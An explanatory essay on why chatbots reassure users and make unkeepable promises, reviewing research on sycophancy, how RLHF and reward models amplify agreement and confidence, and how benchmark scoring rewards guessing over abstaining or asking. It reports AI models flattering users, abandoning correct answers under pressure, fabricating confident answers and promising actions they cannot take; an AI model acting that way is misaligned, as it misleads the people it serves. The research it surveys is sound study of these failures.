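# Why chatbots reassure their users, and how vague requests shape what they promise

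## What reassuring answers look like and how chatbots are trained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce new text piece by piece. Their answers often reassure users that things are fine, or that the chatbot will take care of the problem, whether or not there are grounds for saying so. This causes the most trouble when a request leaves something out, because the chatbot can guess at the missing detail without the user knowing. Researchers have mostly studied parts of this behaviour separately: flattery, overconfidence, failure to ask questions and, more recently, promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping.

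In an invented example of a reassuring answer, a user writes, "Can you sort out the report and make sure it's fine for Friday?" and the chatbot replies, "Absolutely, I'll have it polished and ready." The user has attached no file, and this chatbot runs only when a message arrives.

Much of the comforting tone comes from the word "Absolutely". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among its "boosters", words that signal confidence or emphasis. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a wider family of "interaction-smoothing" behaviour, including excessive validation, face-saving language and compliance by default.

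The reply also assumes which report the user meant and by whose standard it should be fine, though the user specified neither. The word "polished" implies that the standard is good wording, when the user may have cared about whether the figures add up. The reply therefore implies that the chatbot knows the document and what would make it acceptable, but nothing supports this.

The chatbot also promises to act after the reply ends, but it will do nothing between now and Friday unless the user writes again. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the chatbot's tools or runtime can carry out.

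A reassuring tone, a reassuring claim and a promise can each appear without the others. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how companies train language models, gives two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The warm answer calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, and suggests a single practice run, but doesn't predict how the presentation will go. The blunt answer opens with an unfounded prediction, "You'll be fine".

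*The Polite Liar* (2025) gives an example of a claim that neither comforts the user nor promises anything. A user asks when a package will arrive, and the model, which has no access to a shipping database, answers that based on typical shipping times it should take three to five business days. The essay calls this answer fabricated. That is a little strong, since the answer mentions typical times, but the user asked about one package and got an average for packages. A chatbot can also make a promise without offering comfort, even when the request is complete. For example, a chatbot with no scheduler might say, "I will send the reminder at 9:00." The same sentence would be sound if the chatbot had a scheduler and had actually entered the reminder.

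### Reassurance with grounds

Some reassurance is well founded, and medicine has studied it for longer than computer science has studied the unfounded kind. *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* reports evidence for four components of a practitioner's reassurance: gathering data, building a relationship, generic reassurance (in effect, "don't worry") and cognitive reassurance (an explanation the patient can follow). Because gathering data is one of the components, a doctor who asks questions first has already begun to reassure the patient. The general practitioners in *‘No need to worry’* addressed patients' feelings and beliefs, and several of them showed the patient where the symptoms came from and explained the findings of the physical examination.

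For a chatbot, the data it can see takes the place of the examination. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real alerts from the US National Weather Service through a weather assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a neutral prompt and the alerts in view, none of the model's 69 answers denied a hazard. With the same prompt and the alerts removed, 26 of the 69 did, all by implication, describing calm conditions or saying there was no immediate threat while an official alert was active. Fadurudeen built the system and was the only person to label the answers. The categories were also rewritten after a first pass that had put the shipped version of the assistant at 6 of 66 instead of zero. The exact zeros are therefore less reliable than the difference between answers with and without the alerts.

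The same experiment is evidence against the idea that models simply lean towards comfort. On 32 days with no alerts, the model with the neutral prompt raised at least some alarm 28 times, although it could see that the list of alerts was empty. With the shipped product's prompt, which included an instruction to say plainly when there were no alerts, it gave 32 calm answers, and this reassurance was justified.

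### The basic terms

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who meant answers that match the user's beliefs over the truth. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a similar definition and note that other researchers also include undeserved praise, emotional validation and the avoidance of pushback. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement with a false claim from praise of the user, and counts a case only if the model answers correctly without pressure, since a wrong answer may otherwise reflect ignorance. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, but no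 work that checked how people perceive the answers.

The reply about the report is probably sycophantic under the broad definition, since the user plainly hoped for a yes and got one. It isn't sycophantic under the narrow definition, because the user stated no belief for the model to echo.

An *underspecified request* leaves out information on which the right answer depends. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a problem as underspecified if more than one answer remains possible given everything known so far. For example, someone who knows only that an animal can swim cannot yet tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin. They measure how underspecified a problem is by the smallest number of further facts that would always settle the answer. They also distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, in which the words themselves have two readings,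 because a clearly worded request can still lack a necessary fact. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) takes its title from a question in a widely used test set. The question doesn't specify the championship, the date or what counts as rich.

Real users leave out much the same things. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research chatbot, and compared the researchers' opening questions with their final versions. In the 176 pairs where the final version added something, the opening question had lacked the scope (a period, a place, a population) in 45%, the proper technical term in 37%, and the user's preferences about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, but the categories fit the invented exchange well, since "which report" is missing scope and "fine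 by whose standard" is a missing preference.

A *clarifying question* asks for missing information before the model answers or acts. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask where appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses the files. When Fadurudeen gave the weather model no instructions and asked only how to prepare in a given place, in all 69 alert cases it asked what the user was preparing for. It gave no false reassurance, but it also gave no guidance about the place while an alert was in force.

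A *hedge* is wording such as "I think" or "might" that marks a statement as uncertain, the opposite of a booster. Hedges help only if they reflect how confident the model is. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedged sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and used the share that did not contradict the sentence as a rough measure of the model's confidence, from 0 to 1. The average for a given hedge predicted confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with errors of 0.08 to 0.16, but on a different set the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. The averages for different hedges were also close together, so a model's "perhaps" and "likely" often indicated nearly the same confidence. In most models the hedges kept a steady order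 from less to more confident, but in several of them much of that order came from the difference between using a hedge and using none.

These terms overlap in practice. "It will probably be fine" both hedges and reassures, and a clarifying question can have a comforting tone. A chatbot can also state its assumption instead of asking ("I take it you mean the quarterly report"), which lets the user see how it filled the gap. A guess in the user's favour may come from sycophancy or from not knowing what information is missing, and both can produce the same sentence.

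### How companies train a chatbot

Engineers first feed a model very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and John McCain, and ended with calendar notes about the year. A base model that received the request about the report might well continue it with another email.

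The next stage is imitation, called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The model practises the same prediction task on questions paired with good answers, and so learns to respond to a question by answering it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training recipe later models followed, needed about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, which Lambert describes as mostly synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. After this and the later stages of training, Tülu 3 405B answered the question about 2006 in two sentences and stopped.

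An example shows the model one good answer, but not which of two decent answers is better. People also find it easier to choose between two tones than to write a rule for tone, so companies have raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Anderson and colleagues point out that this works well when raters can see success immediately, as with clear explanations or working code. But a rater comparing "Absolutely, I'll have it polished and ready" with "Which report do you mean?" has to choose before the Friday deadline, without knowing whether the report will be ready.

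People cannot read every answer a model produces in training, so engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to people's choices between answers. This model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. The fitting raises the scores of answers people chose and lowers the scores of those they rejected. It doesn't check whether an answer is true, so accuracy counts only to the extent that raters noticed it and preferred it.

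The last step of the classic recipe trains the chatbot to raise that score. The model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT) and the reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning, a set of methods for learning from reward, then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole process, from human choices to this step, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and is the best-known form of preference training. Because it relies on judgments of whole answers, it strongly affects their manner. In Lambert's account, the preference stage of Tülu 3 made the model substantially chattier.

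Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and similar tasks. A program checks the model's work, by running tests or comparing the final answer with a known one, and the result determines the reward. Tülu 3 was trained this way on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained mainly this way, with preference-based reward models added near the end. Shapira and colleagues point out that a checker that favours wrong answers has been badly specified, whereas a reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect what the raters chose.

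OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* gives the same broad order for ChatGPT: a pretrained base model, then fine-tuning on ideal answers, then reinforcement learning with rewards from various sources. The leading companies publish little beyond such outlines. By 2026 their models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train separate specialist models and merge them at the end (nine for Kimi K3, according to Lambert). An outsider therefore cannot tell from a reassuring answer which stage produced it.

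### Four explanations

This leaves room for competing explanations. One is that human raters tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns this preference, and optimisation strengthens it. Another is that tests and automatic checks give credit for a right answer but none for asking a question or admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. A commercial explanation is that companies profit from answers users like and choose their models and updates accordingly. The most sympathetic explanation is that reassurance is not much of a defect, because any cooperative listener fills in what a speaker leaves out, doing so usually helps, and the bad cases are a side effect of a good habit.

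All four explanations could be partly true, so it is most useful to look at where their predictions differ. When a request leaves out a detail, a model shaped by raters should guess what the user hopes is true. A model shaped by scoring should guess even when no answer is more welcome than another. A cooperative model should ask when a wrong guess would have serious consequences. Chatbots may make empty promises because promises please people, or because human conversation is full of them and nobody told the model what its setup can do. It would also help to know whether the behaviour changes with different raters, credit for asking, other commercial incentives, or just better information about the user and the task.

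## The view that people who rate answers reward agreement

If raters are the source of chatbots' reassurance, their choices should show a preference for it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference. They first tested assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that all of them admitted mistakes they hadn't made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. Human feedback was an obvious possible cause, because all of these models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

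Sharma and colleagues then examined preference data that Anthropic had released, to see which features of an answer predicted that a rater would choose it. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive. Truthfulness and assertiveness also predicted the choice, but raters still favored answers that agreed with the user after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human judgments probably drive sycophancy in part.

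Data on past choices cannot show whether training weakens or strengthens such a preference. Shapira and colleagues work this out mathematically. They first take the scores as given and ask how training changes the model's answers. They then ask how raters' choices produce scores that favour agreement.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Preference training balances a high score against staying close to the starting model. A number, β, sets that balance: the larger it is, the harder training pushes for score. For any given prompt, the probabilities that best strike the balance follow a formula:

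new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × score) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Among the answers the model could already give, training makes high-scoring ones more likely and the rest less likely. Practical algorithms only approximate this result.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it 40% of the time and corrects it 60% of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correcting answer scores 0.5. At β = 1, the agreeing answers have total weight 0.4 × exp(1), about 1.09, and the correcting answers 0.6 × exp(0.5), about 0.99, so agreement rises to about 52%. If the pressure increases to β = 4 and the scores stay the same, the weights are about 21.8 and 4.4, and agreement reaches 83%.

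In general, agreement on a prompt rises if and only if the average of exp(β × score) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. When β is small, whether agreement rises depends on the reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting answers. When β is larger, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten scores 3 and the others score 0, while every correcting answer still scores 0.5. The reward gap is then −0.2, and very light training (β = 0.1) lowers agreement slightly, from 40% to 39.6%. At β = 1, however, the few high scores raise agreement to 54%.

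The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees. With the original scores and β = 4, a model that agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing about 7% of the time. A model that never agrees still never agrees, because this mechanism can only amplify an existing tendency to agree.

The same algebra gives a correction. If training subtracts 0.5 from the score of every agreeing answer in the example, the two groups have equal scores and agreement returns to 40%, whatever the value of β. More generally, the penalty for a prompt is the logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' averages of exp(β × score), divided by β, or zero if that is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the ordinary result of training. The model keeps as much as possible of what it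 learned from the other preferences, but the penalty does not reduce agreement below the original 40%.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Both versions need a way to detect agreement with a false belief during training. This is difficult when the user only implies the belief, and a penalized model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Their treatment of the penalty is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether such penalties work in practice.

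### From raters' choices to the reward gap

A reward model can learn to score agreement above correction only from comparisons in which raters choose between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Choices between two agreeing answers only rank those answers against each other.

Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed comparisons by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the agreeing answer's chance of winning and its chance of losing. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, the reward gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds are positive. The half-point gap in the example means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, so optimising for a fairly mild preference at β = 4 is enough to double the rate of agreement.

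Because the average is over log-odds, strong preferences count for more than mild ones. For example, suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine of ten equally common comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. It wins 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward gap favours correction. If the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the result still holds when their bias exceeds the reward model's error.

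This bias need not favour either side of a dispute. If raters prefer the agreeing answer both when a user says that coffee is harmful and when another says that it is healthy, the reward model learns to favour agreement. Collecting equal numbers of opinions from each side would not prevent this.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive or saves the user embarrassment, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also share the user's mistake and choose the answer that matches their own view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be greatest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. This would matter most for a company that learns from its own users' ratings. OpenAI said a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 resulted from putting too much weight on short-term feedback,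 and Shapira and colleagues regard that explanation as consistent with their mechanism.

### How often reward models favour agreement

To measure the gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from existing test sets and added pressure from the user. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"), and others challenged an answer that the model had given. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

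The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when they made a tentative suggestion, and it was similar across test sets and reward models.

They then checked whether the gap predicted behaviour. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. As N grew, agreement with the user's mistake increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative gap. They had measured the gaps on answers from a different model, so the prediction did not depend on scoring the same answers twice. This is good evidence for the amplification step, which is the part of the argument that has held up best.

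The same figures limit how much raters' bias can explain. The reward models favoured correction on 60 to 70% of these prompts, so more training against them should usually make a chatbot less willing to endorse a factual mistake. Agreement can still rise overall if it increases more on some prompts than it decreases on others, and the full reinforcement-learning version of the model in the experiment did agree more often than the version before it. The agreeing answers also came from explicit instructions to agree, so they may score differently from those a model would give unprompted.

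*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports broadly similar results from a different test. Fein and colleagues tested each of five reward models only on questions where it scored the correct answer highest when the user suggested nothing. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models scored agreeing with the user above correcting them in between 24% and 63% of cases. The highest figure came from an older model, but a much newer one, from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 58%. The figure was 31% for the model that led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. Three of the five models scored correction higher in most cases.

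Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by subtracting the part of the reward model's internal activity linked to agreeing with the user. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Users are often right, so a reward model that learns to score agreement highly learns something useful along with the bias.

A reward model can learn to favor sycophancy even when it isn't trained directly on human ratings. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a reward model to choices that Gemma, a Google language model, made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it. Shapira and colleagues had suggested that feedback from explicit rules or other models could avoid raters' biases. The Gemma result shows that written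 rules do not guarantee this, though Gemma may have picked up the bias from people's choices during its training.

### Agreement before preference training

If preference training amplifies agreement, models should already show some agreement before that training begins. Early results conflicted. As Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to this nor removed it. A year later, a researcher writing as nostalgebraist repeated the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

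Several open models come with copies saved at each stage of training, called checkpoints, so researchers can follow the behaviour as it develops. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three such models and three tests. The factual test measures how often a model abandons a correct mathematical or medical answer when the user argues against it. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports, so 50% is neutral. The social test includes requests for personal advice and measures how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. The table gives the results as percentages, where higher figures mean more sycophancy.

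| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
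| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3. OLMo 3's largest increase in the opinion test, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, which uses rewards that a program can check and no raters. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that raters' choices are the main source of sycophancy in these models.

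Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that distinguished agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Supervised fine-tuning examples and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three model families, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also fine-tuning datasets. However, in all three families the answers chosen in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, which supports the view that raters reward agreement. The measure is only suggestive, since a dataset can produce the pattern without making the model more sycophantic.

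The case against the rater explanation has a more serious gap. Many of the fine-tuning examples came from leading commercial models that had already been through preference training. Raters' preferences could therefore have reached the open models through the answers those models learned to imitate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cannot rule it out.

The results also depend on what counts as giving in. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five families and distinguished a claim placed in the prompt ("I think the answer is B") from an objection made after the model had answered. They also separated the claim's effect from how firmly the model had held its answer. If a correct answer leads a wrong one by 3 units and the user's claim moves the model 2 units towards the wrong one, the answer doesn't change. If later training increases the lead to 8 and the claim's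 effect to 4, the answer still doesn't change, so a count of changed answers would not show that the claim's influence had doubled.

On this measure, every base model already responded to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. But just mentioning an option, with a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B", had between 50% and 100% of the effect of the professor's endorsement. This looks more like a text predictor treating the words in its prompt as relevant than like a desire to please.

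The results were different when the user simply objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be measured mostly kept their correct answers, while every later checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, the fine-tuned checkpoint gave in most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate grew at each stage, including preference training.

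Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. In one item, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. In most lineages, the models already yielded before post-training, the training that follows the base model. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra chance of abandoning the verdict when the user disagreed rose from 0.24 to 0.59 soon after developers introduced data containing instructions, while the base model was still being trained. A recent base model may therefore have already learned some of a chatbot's habits, which helps explain why studies of base models disagree.

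Later training raised the average amount of yielding in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median change of 0.11, but it largely determined which questions a model yielded on. For models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the base model predicted little of the final pattern, the fine-tuned checkpoint predicted part of it, and the preference-trained checkpoint predicted most of it. This fits the reward gaps that Shapira and colleagues measured, which are positive on some prompts and negative on others, so preference training could substantially change where a model yields while hardly changing the average.

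Even a clear rise in agreement during preference training may not come from raters. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied the OLMo 3 7B model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pressure rose from 12% to 32%. For about half of the training pairs, nobody had compared the answers. The developers treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than the answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B.

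The larger model happened to be 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and the student model learned this difference. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the ratio between the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the students' rates. Yet only 11 examples in the full dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the chosen answers in those examples wrongly gave in to the user. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal that teaches sycophancy is spread thinly across thousands of ordinary-looking answers.

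The increase of 20 points is much larger than the 3.3 points that Yang and colleagues found for the same stage of the same model family, but differences between their tests probably account for much of the gap. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that all their models could answer, with objections such as "That's wrong!". Yang and colleagues had another model write four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which included justifications and citations, and the fine-tuned model already gave in to those 60.5% of the time. Preference training may have made the model much more responsive to disapproval without reasons and only slightly more responsive to arguments.

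The formula for amplification still holds, because it does not depend on where the scores come from. In DPO, pairs of answers take the place of scores, and a difference between two teacher models can favour agreement just as a rater's bias can. The claim that human raters are the main source of the behaviour is weaker. In the open models that researchers can inspect, much of the behaviour appears before training uses raters' choices directly, and some of the later increase comes from pairs that no rater compared. Commercial models may differ, but outside researchers cannot check because developers do not release the necessary checkpoints.

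### Comfort when the user states no belief

The theory covers agreement with a belief that the user has expressed or implied, so it cannot by itself explain the reply "Absolutely" to the request about the report. Extending it to such replies requires evidence that raters or reward models favour comforting or confident wording for its own sake.

The evidence is strongest for a bias toward confident answers. Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". When X was wrong, all five reward models preferred the direct version, although the hedged one is less misleading. When the researchers hedged the correct answer and stated the wrong one directly, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a similar finding by Leng and colleagues, in which reward models scored the same answer higher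 when a higher confidence rating followed it.

Training on such scores would encourage a model to sound certain even if the user has no preferred answer. This could make it less likely to say that it doesn't know which report the user means. However, none of these tests compared a guess with a clarifying question, and a preference for confident answers could push the model towards a confident "no" as easily as a confident "yes". The findings therefore support the part of the explanation about unfounded certainty, but don't show why the answers would be reassuring. Automatic tests that penalise "I don't know" would also encourage unfounded certainty.

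The biases toward confidence and agreement also seem to be at least partly separate. The method that failed to remove the bias toward agreement did reduce the penalty on hedges in all five reward models, with little loss of general accuracy. But *Reward Bias Substitution*, by Beigi and colleagues, found that sycophancy and excessive length occupied nearly the same region of a reward model's internal representation, and that training a chatbot to exploit one increased the other. A longer, more agreeable answer may therefore be rewarded for both its length and its agreement, even if raters cared about only one.

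A direct test of whether comfort itself is preferred would use pairs of answers that differ in little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) shows how to build such pairs for vagueness. A model rewrites an answer to touch on many aspects without giving detail, then makes that vague version more concrete while keeping roughly the same length, so that length cannot explain which one a reward model prefers. The same approach could pair "I'll take care of it" with an equally long and polite reply that makes no promise.

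The closest evidence on emotional comfort comes from the social test that Yang and colleagues used, since many of its questions ask for advice and contain no factual claim to endorse. During supervised fine-tuning, all three model families became much more likely to validate the user and avoid direct guidance. Preference training then changed the overall social score by between −2.4 and +4.0 points. These models seem to have learned most of their comforting manner by imitating examples. To find out whether raters had already influenced those examples, researchers would need to fine-tune a model on examples written by people or models that had never been trained or selected using people's ratings.

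## The view that scoring rewards a guess over a question

Chatbots also give confident answers when no answer would please the user more than another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The request contained no date for the model to agree with, so a bias towards agreement cannot explain these answers.

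Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech blame chatbots' confident guesses on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". If they are right, a chatbot can fill gaps confidently even if it has no tendency to please users.

### Where wrong guesses come from

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Base models produce hallucinations even when every sentence in their training text is true. They learn spelling well because its patterns recur throughout the text, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only produce a plausible date for a birthday that wasn't in the training text.

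Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts of this kind, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of facts that appear once gives an estimate of how many others never appear at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Country capitals appear repeatedly, and models rarely get them wrong.

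The proof compares writing statements with judging them. It uses a quiz in which half the statements are true and half are random picks from N possible falsehoods. A judge accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/N. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2N) of the quiz, so wrongly accepting one adds that much to the judge's error rate. But the model writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/N, which adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate. A similar step covers true statements that the judge rejects, and the model's error rate is then at least roughly twice the judge's. The result requires the model's probabilities to match, on average, how common statements are in the training text, and base models come close to this.

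A finished chatbot could still avoid these errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain, as OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out. The harder question is why later training doesn't remove more of the guessing.

### Why guessing never loses

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting a question right. The usual scoring gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know."

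Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The nine include MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software repair passes its tests. The exception, WildBench, marks answers from 1 to 10, but its marking guide may still give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that benchmark scores shape models' behaviour because developers in effect optimise for them throughout their work, including when they choose data and training methods. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes the link more direct, because the checker's verdict is the reward. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, IBM engineer Chris Hay compares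 this to giving the model a cookie for each right answer, which never teaches it to say "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

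Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. With the safeguard, all four models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would have rejected it. This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much it has influenced the models that companies release.

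### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for errors. If a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L, then answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

The test sets the penalty at L = t/(1 − t), so that answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above some threshold t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

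At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) If a model is 60% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer. Under ordinary scoring it should answer in both cases.

The same rule works without negative marks. If a test gives 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error, a model that is 60% confident still scores higher on average by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues used this form in their experiments because the incentive is easier to understand.

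They also want tests to state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Researchers have penalised errors before, but usually without telling the model, so the ranking depends on which models happen to suit the penalty the researchers chose. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. If the question states the rule, a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini when the questions state such rules.

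Under the penalty formula, a model that declines everything scores 0, so any model that answers only when its confidence is above the threshold, and judges that confidence correctly, will do at least as well. This answers the worry that penalties would produce models that always decline. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's models, told IBM that a model that always says "I don't know" isn't very useful either.

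Judging confidence correctly is the harder condition. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Later training may therefore weaken the ability that the remedy depends on. However, an examiner can check whether a model answers and abstains at suitable rates as the threshold changes, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence in words.

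### Judging only the first reply

Under these penalties, a clarifying question scores no better than giving up. Suppose the user in the invented exchange has two reports and doesn't indicate which one needs work. A chatbot that picks one has an even chance of being right, so ordinary scoring gives the guess 0.5 on average and "Which report do you mean?" 0. A penalty of 3 for a wrong guess lowers that average to −1, so the question now scores higher than the guess, but still the same as "I don't know". Once the user answers, the chatbot can work on the right report every time, but scoring only the chatbot's first reply leaves out that gain.

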